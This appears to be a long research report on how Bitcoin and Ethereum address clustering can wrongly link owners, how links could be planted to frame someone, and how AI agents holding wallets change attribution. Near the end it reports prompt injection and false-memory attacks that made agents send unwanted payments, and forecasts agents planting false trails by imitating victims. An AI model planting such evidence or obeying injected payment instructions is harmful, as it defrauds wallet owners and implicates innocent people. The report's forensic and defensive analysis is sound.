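A planted link is a false merge that somebody causes on purpose so that suspicion falls on the wrong person. Someone hiding a link wants analysts to miss a true connection and doesn't much care whom they suspect instead. Most of the known techniques were developed for hiding links, and the false merges they cause are by-products.

### Signatures and choices

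The two heuristics differ in who can make them link the wrong addresses. Suppose an extortionist who uses address X wants investigators to think that A1, which belongs to the payer in the running example, is part of his operation. He cannot sign for A1, so he cannot spend from it together with X. Sending money to A1 does not add it to his cluster either, because the common-input heuristic links only addresses used as inputs to the same transaction.

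Even if a common-input link between X and A1 is false, somebody with A1's key signed something. The owner may have taken part in a joint transaction, a company may sign on the owner's behalf, or the key may have passed to someone else. Investigators can look into each possibility, and a judge can fairly ask a defendant which one happened, although the defendant may not know the answer if a company did the signing.

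A payer can create a false change link without the payee's cooperation, because the payer or the payer's software determines nearly everything that a change rule examines, such as the amounts and where the change goes. The extortionist could therefore pay A1 in a way that makes it look like his own change address, and the owner of A1 may not notice.

A change link is therefore stronger evidence against the payer than against the payee, because the payer created the transaction pattern it is based on. A payee can be drawn into a suspect's cluster solely through someone else's actions. Fröwis and colleagues warned, without describing an actual case, that people who know a rule's assumptions could exploit them, either with specially crafted joint transactions or by causing a change rule to merge a sender's cluster with a receiver's.

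Someone who plants a link this way loses the money and brings the victim into their own cluster, so the trick makes sense only if investigators already suspect that cluster. It also leaves traces. The victim will either have an invoice for the payment or be unable to explain it, and will probably spend the money alongside their own funds, using software that behaves differently from the planter's. If the transaction patterns on a trail change immediately after a disputed hop, the money probably changed hands there.

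### Transactions that several owners sign

In a CoinJoin, several people agree on one transaction, and each signs for their own inputs after checking that their outputs are in it. If many outputs are the same size, an outsider cannot tell which input paid for which output, as the participants intend. An analyst who applies the common-input heuristic to a CoinJoin merges all the participants' clusters into one.

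Fröwis and colleagues clustered the ledger up to the end of April 2018 without any safeguard against CoinJoins. Of about 40 million clusters, 723,247, or just under 2%, contained at least one CoinJoin. On average, each of those clusters had 17 addresses that had taken part in a CoinJoin.

The usual remedy is to identify CoinJoins and exclude them before clustering. Early ones were easy to spot. *When the cookie meets the blockchain* (2017) reports finding 78,697 transactions that matched the pattern of JoinMarket, a marketplace for arranging CoinJoins. Of these, 60,187 formed a single connected group, which would be unlikely if they were ordinary payments that matched by accident. The paper left open whether JoinMarket's transactions could become harder to spot.

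Detectors have since had to keep up with new CoinJoin designs. *Adoption and Actual Privacy of Decentralized CoinJoin Implementations in Bitcoin* (2021) reports that a January 2020 change to Wasabi, a wallet with a built-in CoinJoin service, made the original rule for recognising its CoinJoins obsolete. *Analysis of Input-Output Mappings in Coinjoin Transactions with Arbitrary Values* (2025) reports that BlockSci's detector missed many later CoinJoins and flagged many transactions that were not CoinJoins. It also reports that rules written for particular services matched the known transactions of the Whirlpool service perfectly and those of Wasabi almost perfectly.

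They could check their rules because they had lists of real CoinJoins, some obtained by querying the coordinators, the servers that organise the transactions. This check is impossible for a service whose transactions nobody has listed. In *No Country for Old Privacy*, Hawkins, Levett and Shahandashti (2026) applied a broad filter to the ledger from September 2016 to April 2025. They found about 5 million candidates, usually under 1% of transactions, but acknowledged that they could not measure the filter's accuracy without ground truth.

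Hawkins and colleagues' filter found almost no CoinJoins after the spring of 2024, when the authorities arrested Whirlpool's developers and Wasabi's official coordinator was about to close. But smaller coordinators then appeared for Wasabi users, and the 2025 study had to allow for them in its rules. The filter was also broad enough to catch some ordinary payments, so a fall to nearly zero is hard to believe. They accept that some activity may have moved to transaction formats the filter does not cover.

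Even the definition of a CoinJoin varies. *Quality over Quantity* (Smolenkova, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) includes any transaction with more than one input address and more than one output address, and so counts 163 million CoinJoins, about 14% of all transactions. This definition would include T1 in the running example, even though T1 has a single payer. An expert who testifies to having excluded CoinJoins should therefore explain how they identified them.

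Sometimes it is unclear whether investigators excluded CoinJoins. In the investigation of Wall Street Market, a large darknet market, the US Postal Service used commercial tracing software and then asked a payment company for a customer's details. Deuber and colleagues note that the criminal complaint does not indicate that anyone excluded CoinJoins. Nothing suggests that the trail was wrong, and one suspected administrator later confessed. But Deuber and colleagues argue that a confession cannot justify the request in hindsight, because the investigators needed sufficient grounds for suspicion when they made it.

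A PayJoin is much harder to recognise. In this kind of payment the payee also contributes an input and gets it back as part of a larger output. Had the shop in T1 added 0.2 bitcoin from an earlier sale at its address S0, the ledger would show this:

```
A1 (0.6) + A2 (0.5) + S0 (0.2)  ->  S (1.2) + A3 (0.0999)   fee 0.0001
```

On the ledger, this PayJoin looks like an ordinary payment by someone with three addresses. The common-input heuristic puts the shop's S0 in the customer's cluster, and the payment appears to be 1.2 when it was 1.0. Nansen's *What Is Transaction Clustering in Crypto?* lists PayJoin, CoinJoin and some multi-signature arrangements among the things that can invalidate the heuristic. A detector that looks for many participants or equal outputs will miss a PayJoin. The best evidence is outside the ledger, in the shop's invoice, which gives a different amount from the transaction,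 and in both parties' wallet records. An outsider cannot use a PayJoin to frame anybody, because payer and payee must both sign.

Some joint transactions are made for trade rather than privacy. The news site Blockspace describes how people sell digital collectibles on Bitcoin marketplaces. The seller signs only their own part of a transaction, which offers the item at the asking price, and publishes it. Any buyer can then add their money, sign for it and complete the sale. *BRC20 Snipping Attack* (2025) describes this mechanism, the partially signed transaction, as the basis of the trade.

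These sales weaken the rule that an outsider cannot bring a victim's address into a cluster. The seller did sign, but without knowing who the buyer would be. If the buyer is a thief, the common-input heuristic puts the seller in the thief's cluster, and the thief may have picked that seller. Analysts can recognise these sales because the ledger shows that the seller's signature covers only part of the transaction, and the marketplace should have a record of the listing.

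### One signer, several owners

The common-input heuristic also fails when one party signs for several owners, as exchanges do for their customers. In 2023, a project called Block21M made a similar mistake with inscriptions, which are pieces of data, such as pictures, attached to small amounts of bitcoin. It found that a single public key had created 64% of all inscriptions and concluded that one entity owned most of them. According to Protos' *Bitcoin Ordinals community debunks majority ownership claim*, the key belonged to UniSat, a website that creates inscriptions for paying customers, who then own them. Others corrected the claim within hours, but it had already led to speculation about money laundering.

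The UniSat case is also relevant to KeyLinker, a clustering method that links addresses of different formats when they share a public key. Smolenkova and colleagues write that it produces no false merges. This is true of keys, because the linked addresses are mathematically derived from the same one. But a company can use one key on behalf of thousands of people, so the method can still be wrong about who owns the addresses.

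Several people can also control one address. A multi-signature address might require any two of three keys, held by a buyer, a seller and an arbitrator. A payment from it shows that two of the three signed, but the third may not have known about it.

Keys can also change owners when people sell wallets, inherit them or lose them to thieves, and the ledger doesn't record the change if the coins don't move. The cluster then includes payments by successive owners, and an analyst may attribute an earlier owner's payments to a later one. A key found on a suspect's computer likewise shows who had it on the day of the search, but someone else may have used it years before.

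The best-documented example is Mt. Gox, which imported keys from its customers. Harrigan and Fretter found that most of the 0.01% of transactions that enlarged clusters the most during the exchange's lifetime spent money from the Mt. Gox cluster. A single key sold privately would not enlarge a cluster that much.

| Source of the false link | Who has to take part | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
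| Misleading change pattern | The payer alone | The payee's invoices; a change of habits after the hop |
| CoinJoin | Every participant signs | The shape of the transaction; the coordinator's records |
| PayJoin | Payer and payee | An invoice that doesn't match the amount; both wallets |
| Marketplace sale | The seller signs in advance, and any buyer completes it | The partial signature; the listing |
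| Shared custody | The custodian signs | The custodian's customer accounts |
| Transferred key | Old and new holders, or a thief | Messages, devices, and the dates of key files |

### Unsolicited payments

Anyone can send money to an address without its owner's consent. Analysts call such a payment dust when it is tiny. If the recipient's wallet later spends the dust together with other coins, the common-input heuristic correctly links the addresses, which can expose the recipient's other addresses. Investigators use the technique too. The tracing company Merkle Science describes sending small sums to an exchange's deposit address and following them to the exchange's main wallet.

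Dust can also make a person seem to have dealt with criminals. In August 2022, shortly after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, somebody used it to send small sums to the publicly known addresses of celebrities and cryptocurrency executives. The Treasury later announced that it would not prioritise enforcing its reporting rules against the recipients. The ledger was accurate and no clustering rule had failed, but a program that scores people by their contact with sanctioned addresses would have counted these payments as contact. Outgoing payments are better evidence of dealings, because the owner of an address normally has to sign them.

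### Look-alike addresses

Some Ethereum records that look like outgoing payments are false because of address poisoning, a scam that exploits the way wallets shorten addresses to their first and last few characters. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains that the scammer generates an address that matches both ends of one the victim has dealt with, then gets it into the victim's transaction history with a transfer of nothing, a tiny sum, or a counterfeit token. The scammer hopes the victim will copy the wrong address next time.

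*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a victim who sent 0.05 ether to an address in May 2024, possibly as a test. Within minutes, a scammer had placed a look-alike address in the victim's transaction history. About an hour later, the victim sent the look-alike address about $70 million in the form of 1,155 wrapped bitcoin, a token that tracks bitcoin's price.

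One study found about 56 million address-poisoning transfers on Ethereum between November 2022 and May 2025, and 4,209 mistaken payments worth about $166 million. *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (2025) covers two years on both Ethereum and BSC, another blockchain, and reports 270 million attempts against 17 million victims, with losses of at least $83.8 million.

Many of these transfers appear on the ledger as payments from the target to the scammer, although the target did not start them. Dau and colleagues found nearly 15 million transfers that used genuine tokens, and 80% of those appear this way. This is possible because the amount is zero, and the program that runs the token doesn't need the owner's permission to transfer zero tokens. The share is 99.7% for counterfeit tokens, because whoever writes a token's program decides what it records.

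A chart that draws an arrow for every recorded transfer would therefore falsely show millions of people paying scammers. An analyst can catch the mistake quickly by checking who signed the transaction and whether any genuine money moved. These false payment records don't by themselves put the target in the scammer's cluster. When the scam works, the victim signs and sends a real payment, so an investigator who sees a large sum go to a criminal's address should consider that the payer may have been cheated.

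Dau and colleagues also propose ways to recognise poisoning addresses run by the same group, based on patterns such as the amounts sent, the fee settings and the contracts used. They found that individual addresses tend to repeat the same choices, which suggests automation. Like Reactor's behavioural rules, these methods could mistake two groups that run the same software for one.

### Wrong labels

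An accurate cluster can still implicate the wrong person if its label is wrong. Fröwis and colleagues warn that unreliable or "intentionally misplaced" tags could cast suspicion on innocent people or even lead to false convictions. If a database accepts reports from the public, planting a label may be easier than planting a link, because it requires no signature or knowledge of clustering rules. Even a label added in good faith can mislead. Fröwis and colleagues point out that the tag "ransomware" on an address could refer to the criminal or to the victim.

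Smolenkova and colleagues combined several public label sets and had to resolve conflicts by hand, such as addresses tagged as both a mixer and an exchange. To train their program, they treated a transaction as illicit if any address in it had an illicit label, and they spread labels across clusters. These rules may be acceptable for training, but they could let a single bad label mark every participant in a joint transaction as illicit.

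One safeguard, from the 2017 paper by Ermilov and his co-authors, is to block a merge when the two clusters have incompatible labels, such as "exchange" and "darknet market". This prevents some false merges, but a false label could also block a correct merge.

### Argued but not observed

No published case appears to show someone deliberately causing a false merge to incriminate another person. The documented false merges come from CoinJoins, shared custody and imported keys, and nobody involved seems to have meant to frame anyone. The Tornado Cash payments and poisoning transfers are deliberate, but they create misleading payment records, not false ownership links. The possibility of planting a link is inferred from how the clustering rules work, and the inference is sound.

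Smolenkova and colleagues come closest to statistical evidence of manipulation. When they added information from a change heuristic to a program for detecting illicit transactions, its performance did not improve and sometimes got worse. They attribute this to criminals evading the heuristic, but change heuristics of this kind often fail by accident, which is a simpler explanation. Even if criminals were responsible, they would have been hiding links rather than creating false ones.

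The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful planted link looks like any other link. But most criminals have more to gain from disappearing than from framing a particular stranger. Anyone trying to manipulate the results of Reactor's behavioural rules would also need to know them, which is a reason to keep them secret.

### Can software flag a planted link?

In 2026, Schnoering and colleagues tested a neural network meant to find doubtful merges. Its input for each address includes the number, amounts and dates of the address's transactions, and the same features of its neighbours. During training, the network learns to place addresses from the same heuristic cluster close together and addresses from different clusters far apart. A second step then joins the addresses within each cluster, closest first, and flags any join that spans too large a distance. A flag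 means that two parts of a cluster resemble each other less than addresses in the same cluster usually do.

The network learns from the heuristics' own output, including its errors. If these errors are rare and haphazard, the network still learns the common pattern and the errors stand out, which would explain why it removed more than half of the wrongly joined pairs in the test with named organisations. But if an error is systematic, the network will learn it as normal.

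The version that did best on the organisations separated only 14% of the falsely joined CoinJoin pairs. The researchers explain that CoinJoin participants are close together in the transaction graph, and the network had learned to treat closeness as a sign of common ownership. They then added 1,000 graphs built around known CoinJoins to the training data and trained the network to push the participants apart. The share of pairs separated rose to 51.5%, leaving nearly half still joined.

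Nobody has a collection of known planted links to train the network on. It might still flag a clumsy one, since the victim's habits would differ from the planter's. But the network flags links that look abnormal, and a careful planter would try to make the link look normal. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a link is genuine.

A flag does not prove an error, because the network also separated some of the organisations' addresses that belonged together. Defence lawyers could reasonably use a flag to request a manual check of the transaction that caused the merge.

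### How much a chance of planting weakens a link

Even a small chance of planting can greatly reduce the value of a link. Suppose a method finds 70% of true links, close to the recall Müller and colleagues measured on reported addresses, and links two strangers' addresses by accident 0.1% of the time. A link is then 0.7/0.001, or 700, times as likely if the addresses share an owner as if they do not. If the odds of common ownership were 1 to 1,000 before the analysis, the link raises them to 0.7 to 1, a probability of about 41%.

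Now suppose that, if the owners are different, there is also a 2% chance that somebody planted the link. That raises the chance of a false link from 0.1% to about 2.1%. The link then favours common ownership by only about 33 to 1, and the probability of common ownership falls to about 3%. The table also shows the result when other evidence has already raised the starting odds to 1 to 10.

| Chance of planting | Strength of the link | Probability from odds of 1 to 1,000 | Probability from odds of 1 to 10 |
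|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 to 1 | 41% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 350 to 1 | 26% | 97% |
| 2% | 33 to 1 | 3% | 77% |

With a 2% chance of planting, better clustering would hardly help, because removing every accidental error would only improve the ratio from 33 to 35. The experts in the Bitcoin Fog case argued about the accidental error rate, which matters a great deal unless somebody had a reason to plant a link, in which case it matters very little.

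A 2% chance that someone planted the link would be far too high for two addresses chosen at random. It might be reasonable if the link rests on a guess about which output is change and a rival or former partner knew the defendant's address. It should usually be much lower for a common-input link, because the planter has to obtain the victim's signature, either directly or through a sale or service. These estimates are guesses, since nobody has measured how often people plant links, and AI agents could make planting cheaper.

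More links of the same kind may not strengthen the evidence. If errors came only from independent accidents, two links would favour common ownership by 700 × 700, or 490,000 to 1. But someone who can plant one link can usually plant another. If a planter would always plant both, the chance of seeing two links when the owners are different is still about 2%, while the chance of seeing two when the owner is the same is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The ratio is about 25 to 1, weaker evidence than a single link.

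Corroborating evidence is much stronger when it comes from a source that whoever planted the false trail could not easily tamper with, such as an exchange account that the suspect opened with a passport and used to receive the money.

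## What changes when AI agents hold the wallets

An AI agent has no identity documents, so its operator (the person or organisation that deploys it) usually opens the account it spends from. The kind of account determines who can sign a payment, and therefore what a signature on the ledger proves.

### How an agent comes to control money

The simplest arrangement is an account with a company that keeps the keys. Coinbase offers one, which an agent logs in to with an emailed one-time code. The agent can then send dollar tokens, trade or pay for services without handling a private key, while Coinbase enforces a spending limit for each session and checks transfers against US sanctions lists. Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes a version in which the key exists only as two shares, both needed for every signature. The agent sees neither share, and the user sets daily or monthly limits and can list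 the addresses the agent may pay.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, adds another company to the chain. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a developer sets a maximum amount and an expiry time for each payment session, and a wallet at Coinbase or Stripe's subsidiary Privy signs the payments. The service began as a preview, and The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* reports its full release.

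An account can also be a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. Its owner can set it to let an agent's key spend at most $50 a day, for example, and the network will reject anything above that. Ethereum's main standard for such accounts is ERC-4337. A newer feature, EIP-7702, lets people add similar rules to an existing account without moving their money.

Finally, the operator can give the agent a private key. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls this autonomous signing and distinguishes it from delegated execution, in which an agent acts within permissions that someone else has granted. He compares a private key to a bearer asset, because whoever has it controls the money.

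| Arrangement | Who sets the limits | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet service | The user, through the company | Somebody using the customer's login, or the customer's agent, asked for the payment |
| Smart-contract account | The owner, in the account's program | Somebody with an authorised key made a payment that the program allows |
| Key held by the agent | Nobody, though the operator can keep the balance small | Somebody had the key |

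### What x402 carries

The most widely used payment standard for agents is x402, which Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed and the Linux Foundation now maintains. An agent asks a website for data, and the site replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and sends it back. A company acting as a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee, known as gas. The site then releases the data.

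Several reports have counted these payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 280 days on Base, a network Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the tracing company TRM Labs, counts payments on three networks. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total, and Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) includes every payment of the same technical form.

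| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | All x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

The values differ so much because nothing on the ledger marks a payment as x402. On Base alone, Ling and colleagues found $772 million in payments of the right form, but only $44.1 million went through a known facilitator. Nearly all of Bitquery's $2.6 billion went through one bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains.

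Very little of the money seems to come from agents. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of this, roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. Hodge assumed that agents pay varying amounts, so an agent that buys the same weather report every hour would count as a script. Hodge accepts that this may make the estimate too low. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a more optimistic reading by Chainalysis, which counted more than 138 million payments on Base and took faster spending and repeat funding as signs of routine use.

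Most of what researchers know about agents' trails is therefore knowledge about automated payments in general.

### Clustering without inputs or change

Base, Ethereum and Solana keep a balance for each account, as a bank does. Suppose the payer in the running example has $110 in tokens and pays the shop $100. The ledger subtracts 100 from one balance and adds 100 to the other. The remaining $10 never moves, and the payment comes from a single account. Neither of the main Bitcoin heuristics applies, because there is no change to identify and there are no other inputs to link.

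This loss is partly offset because people on these networks tend to keep using one account, so their history is in one place. People who use several accounts are harder to follow, and analysts have had to find other ways to link those accounts.

The best-known substitute uses exchanges. An exchange gives each customer a deposit address and forwards whatever arrives there to one of its main wallets, so two accounts that pay into the same deposit address probably belong to the same customer. *Tutela* (2022), the paper behind a free privacy-checking tool for Ethereum, describes how to find deposit addresses without the exchange's help. The tool looks for an address that receives a payment and, within a set time, forwards nearly the same amount to a known exchange wallet. If account E1 sends 2 ether to D at noon and D forwards 1.999 to the exchange ten minutes later, D is probably a deposit address.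 When E2 pays into D a month later, the tool links E1 and E2.

The deposit-address rule can group unrelated people even when it identifies the deposit address correctly. If a seller asks buyers to pay straight into the seller's own exchange account, every buyer appears to be the same person as the seller. An x402 seller who did this would put all its customers' agents in one cluster. *Tutela* therefore overstates the rule's reliability when it attributes any uncertainty in the clusters to uncertainty about which addresses are deposit addresses. The rule also needs no signature from the person it implicates, so it lacks the protection that the common-input heuristic gives to strangers.

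The tool uses the ledger to calculate a confidence score for each suspected deposit address. This score is not an error rate, and measuring the error rate would require exchanges' customer records.

*Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (Stütz, Stifter and colleagues, 2026) mentions two more rules from earlier research. One looks for people who use several accounts to collect from the same token giveaway. The other uses the permissions that owners give other accounts to spend their tokens, since people sometimes authorise another account of their own. Together with the deposit rule, these grouped 17.9% of the accounts active in Ethereum's first four years. Nobody knows how many of the remaining accounts also belonged to someone with several accounts.

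Stütz and colleagues propose linking addresses across blockchains through shared keys. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the same signature mathematics, so one private key can control an address on each. The researchers collected the public keys that signatures reveal on six blockchains and found 1,604,614 keys in use on at least two of them. If the common-input heuristic groups addresses A1 and A2 on Bitcoin, and the same two keys control two Ethereum accounts, an analyst can link those accounts even though nothing on Ethereum connects them. However, a false merge on Bitcoin, such as one from a PayJoin, would wrongly link the Ethereum accounts too. The method also covers few accounts, because only 497,178 keys, about 0.2% of the Ethereum keys in the study, appeared on both Bitcoin and Ethereum.

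Reuse of a key is strong evidence of one holder, unless the key was lost or stolen or the holders use threshold signing, in which several parties produce one signature together. Stütz and colleagues set threshold signing aside because few people used it. Circle's two-share agent wallets use it, so this exception will matter more if they become popular.

### Why the Bitcoin results do not carry over

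Clustering rules designed for Bitcoin may need changes even on similar blockchains. Cardano transactions, like Bitcoin's, have inputs, outputs and change, but some Cardano addresses belong to programs, and anybody who meets a program's conditions can spend from its address. Chegenizadeh, Rafati Niya and Tessone (2025), in *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain*, therefore excluded those addresses when they applied the common-input heuristic. They still got nine clusters of more than 200,000 addresses each. These could be large exchanges or false merges, and cluster size alone is not enough to tell which.

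The published error rates for Bitcoin measure clustering rules that do not apply on Base. For example, a change heuristic's false discovery rate of 0.02% on peel chains does not help an analyst estimate how often two customers share a deposit address.

The same goes for the court rulings. When Judge Moss admitted Reactor's results in the Bitcoin Fog case, one of his reasons was academic approval of the common-input heuristic. An expert who has grouped accounts on Base used a different method, and a judge applying Rule 702 should ask for evidence about that method. SEC v. Balina does not help, because nobody in that case disputed whose address it was. The question in D'Aloia of which tokens went where can arise with any account that mixes money from several sources, whether a person or an agent runs it.

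### When one company pays for everybody

On Bitcoin, the owner of the money usually submits the transaction and pays the fee. In an x402 payment, the agent signs and the facilitator submits, so the address that sent the transaction belongs to the facilitator. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 paying accounts on Base and only 129 facilitator addresses, so an analyst who mistook the submitting address for the payer would group all those accounts into at most 129 clusters. The mistake is easy to avoid because the token transfer record contains the signer's address. Ling and colleagues identified payers from that record and left facilitators out of their payment graph because including them would have joined unrelated operators.

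Smart-contract accounts can mislead investigators in a similar way. *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (2023) explains that a company called a bundler collects operations from many accounts and submits them as one transaction. Someone used to Bitcoin could mistake this for a joint payment by one owner, but the accounts may belong to strangers. *Exploring the Power Consumption of ERC-4337 Bundling on Server Infrastructure* (2026) notes that there are few public bundlers, so the same companies will keep appearing alongside unrelated people.

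Fee sponsorship also removes a useful clue. An ordinary Ethereum account needs some ether before it can pay anyone, so analysts can try to trace who sent it. Coinbase and Circle cover fees for agents' payments, as does the agent wallet service Bankr on networks where it supports sponsorship. An agent using one of these services may never receive any ether.

Analysts can still look at where an agent's dollar tokens came from. Ling and colleagues note that research on fake trading treats a common funder as one of the strongest signs of common control. But a company that holds wallets for its customers may fund them all from one treasury, which can produce exactly the same funding pattern as a ring of fake buyers.

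Suppose a platform funds 500 wallets for 500 customers, and a fraudster funds 500 wallets for personal use. A rule that links every pair of wallets with the same funder makes 124,750 links in each group. Only the links in the fraudster's group connect wallets with the same owner, so precision is 50%, and nothing about the funding shows which group has a single owner.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* addresses this by checking whether the money returns to its source. One operator, lnpay, seeded 337 wallets with identical sums of $50 or $40. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98.34% of the money it received returned to the wallets' funder. A payment processor has no obvious reason to send a seller's takings back to whoever funded the buyers. However, Ling and his colleagues do not claim that every such cluster has one controller. They classify 63.78% of the payments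 as internal to linked groups, and a further 21.20% as provably fictitious because those payments went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop.

### When one operator has many wallets

Automation also makes false splits more likely. In the raw data on Base, it takes 112 paying wallets to account for half of all x402 payments, but after Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets by operator, it took only three operators.

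Ordinary good practice can make one person's accounts harder to link. Base's *Wallet setup* advises people who use Bankr to create a dedicated account and keep the agent's wallet apart from their own. This limits what a faulty agent can lose, but it also splits one person's money between at least two accounts that may have little in common on the ledger. An operator could also give one agent a Coinbase wallet, a second agent a Circle wallet and a third agent its own key. Unless the operator funded all three from the same account, the rules described so far would probably link none of them.

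The links may instead come from outside the ledger. In *Pseudonymity at Risk*, Smirnov, Schmid and Victor (2026) study how social media posts and leaked data can connect Ethereum accounts to people. Businesses that sell to agents also reveal such clues because they have to advertise. Ling and his colleagues identified the largest operators by looking up which web domain had listed each receiving address in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services.

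### Owner, key holder and decision-maker

At least three parties might count as the controller of an agent's wallet. Suppose a researcher gives an agent $20 to buy market data. The researcher owns the money, Coinbase's systems hold the key, and the agent chooses the seller. The agent may then read a web page that leads it to buy something else. An analyst who correctly attributes the wallet to the researcher could still be wrong to conclude that the researcher chose the seller.

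An outgoing payment is weaker evidence of the owner's choices when an AI agent holds the wallet than when a person does. Hodge points out that no human approves an x402 payment between the agent's signature and the facilitator's submission.

A registry called ERC-8004, which opened on Ethereum in January 2026, could help separate these roles. It gives each agent an identity that records an owner and a payout wallet, and may name operators who can act for the agent. The payout wallet starts as the owner's address. Changing it requires a signature proving control of the new wallet, and transferring the agent to another owner clears the payout wallet. An investigator could in principle look up who owned an agent on a given day.

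In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents, partly because platforms register agents in bulk. The registry shows who holds an entry, but the holder may be the platform rather than its customer.

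Most reviewers on each blockchain behaved like coordinated fake accounts, including 90.6% of those on Base, where posting a review cost a median of $0.0027. Hodge's strict test for agents accepts registration as one of two alternative signs of a real agent, so someone who wants a script to pass as an agent can meet that part of the test for very little money by registering it.

### The case that agents make planted links more likely

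Simple programs already provide the cheap labour that people usually cite first when they fear AI agents will poison clusters. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments on Base for $355,583 in fees, about a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators would pay those fees. Address poisoning is also done in bulk, and the figures in *Blockchain Address Poisoning* imply about one success in 41,000 attempts.

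Simple programs are bad at varying their behavior. Three wallets that made 27 million payments to themselves all stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. Nine facilitator addresses each handled between 3.24% and 3.26% of the traffic, which strongly suggests one operator dividing the work evenly. An AI agent could pay irregularly, buy things that make sense together and keep up a false identity for months. It could also study somebody's public payments and copy their habits.

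One of the few checks that work against a planted link is to look for a change of habits after the disputed payment. A planter can defeat this check by having an agent imitate the victim's habits. A patient forger could always have imitated one target, but few would have thought it worth the time. Agents would make imitation practical against many targets, and even a small rise in the chance of planting greatly weakens a link as evidence.

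Agents can also be victims. Someone planting false evidence normally struggles to get a victim's signature, but an agent may supply it by following instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection). *Hardening x402* (2026) lists fraudulent payments caused this way among the known weaknesses of the x402 standard. A list of permitted recipients would stop many of these payments if the operator set one up.

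### The case that agents are easier to trace

An agent on a mainstream service leaves far more records than a person with a private wallet. AWS can log and trace every call to its payment system. The x402 request contains the address of the resource, a description and a reason. *Hardening x402* warns that these three fields go in plain text to the seller and the facilitator before the payment settles. The paper treats this as a privacy problem, but they would also help an investigator decide whether a payment was for weather data or stolen passwords.

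Investigators also have few companies to ask. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, the largest of which handled 63.54% of the payments. According to Hodge, 99.6% of the value across three networks was in USDC, a dollar token that Circle issues. Circle can freeze USDC at any address, whereas Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this.

Regular payments are weaker evidence of fake traffic than they seem, because genuine agents are automated too. Identical amounts and exact intervals did expose the fake traffic on Base, but an agent that pays a tenth of a cent for each request will also produce thousands of identical payments. An analyst who relied on regularity could easily mistake an honest agent for a money launderer's script. Ling and his colleagues still give some weight to perfectly regular timing over months, although a scheduled agent might show the same pattern. They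 also trained classifiers on human judgements, and these flagged 87.82% of the otherwise unexplained payers as behaving like fakes. They warn that the people who labelled the examples may have had a stereotype of what an agent looks like.

The argument for relying on logs is strong in the ordinary case, where somebody uses a commercial wallet and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Logs can clear up most of the accidental errors described above, since a platform knows which of its 500 wallets belongs to which customer. They help much less against someone deliberately planting a false trail, who can choose an agent with its own key and avoid every service that keeps records. Even then, that person has to get the money from somewhere, and the seller or the victim may have kept useful evidence. Freezing an account can help recover money but doesn't show who owns the account, and a freeze based on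 a false cluster would hurt a bystander.

AI agents change the scale of deliberate deception more than its nature, since a patient human could already use every trick an agent might use. Their effect on attribution may matter sooner, because when software signs without asking anyone, proving who owns the wallet is no longer strong evidence of who chose to make the payment.

### Incidents and tests

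In most known incidents, people took money from agents. In March 2025, somebody got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency on social media, and queued instructions that made it send 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Its developer said that nobody had manipulated the model itself. On the ledger, the payment looked like any other from the agent's wallet.

In an experiment that year, researchers at Princeton University got a similar result by planting false memories in agents built with ElizaOS, a popular toolkit. The agents then sent cryptocurrency to the wrong address, in payments that had valid signatures but that no owner had wanted. This supports the worry that agents can be victims.

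Agents have performed more impressively in tests of theft. In December 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which ten AI models attacked simulated copies of 405 smart contracts that real thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models broke 207. Models have improved a great deal since. An agent that can work out how to rob a contract could surely learn the much simpler rules of clustering. But a thief can measure success by the amount stolen, while someone who plants a false link cannot see whether it fooled the tracing company's software without having that software.

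No published incident or test appears to show an AI agent deliberately poisoning a cluster. The claim that agents will do so, or make it common, is a forecast, reasonably based on how the clustering rules work and what agents can already do in other tasks. The lack of cases is weak evidence against it, partly because Hodge is right that a payment by an agent and one by a script leave the same record. An investigator who found a planted link could not tell from the ledger that an agent was responsible.

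Researchers could test the forecast without harming anyone by having agents make payments on a simulated ledger like that of Gong and colleagues. They could instruct only some of the agents to incriminate another user, then compare the false links from the two groups to measure the effect of the instructions.

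## Tracing an agent's misuse to the people responsible

When an AI agent makes a criminal payment, an investigator has to find out which wallet paid, which agent controlled it, who operated that agent, and what the operator intended or should have prevented. The ledger shows only which wallet paid. The rest depends on companies' records, some of which are kept for only a few weeks.

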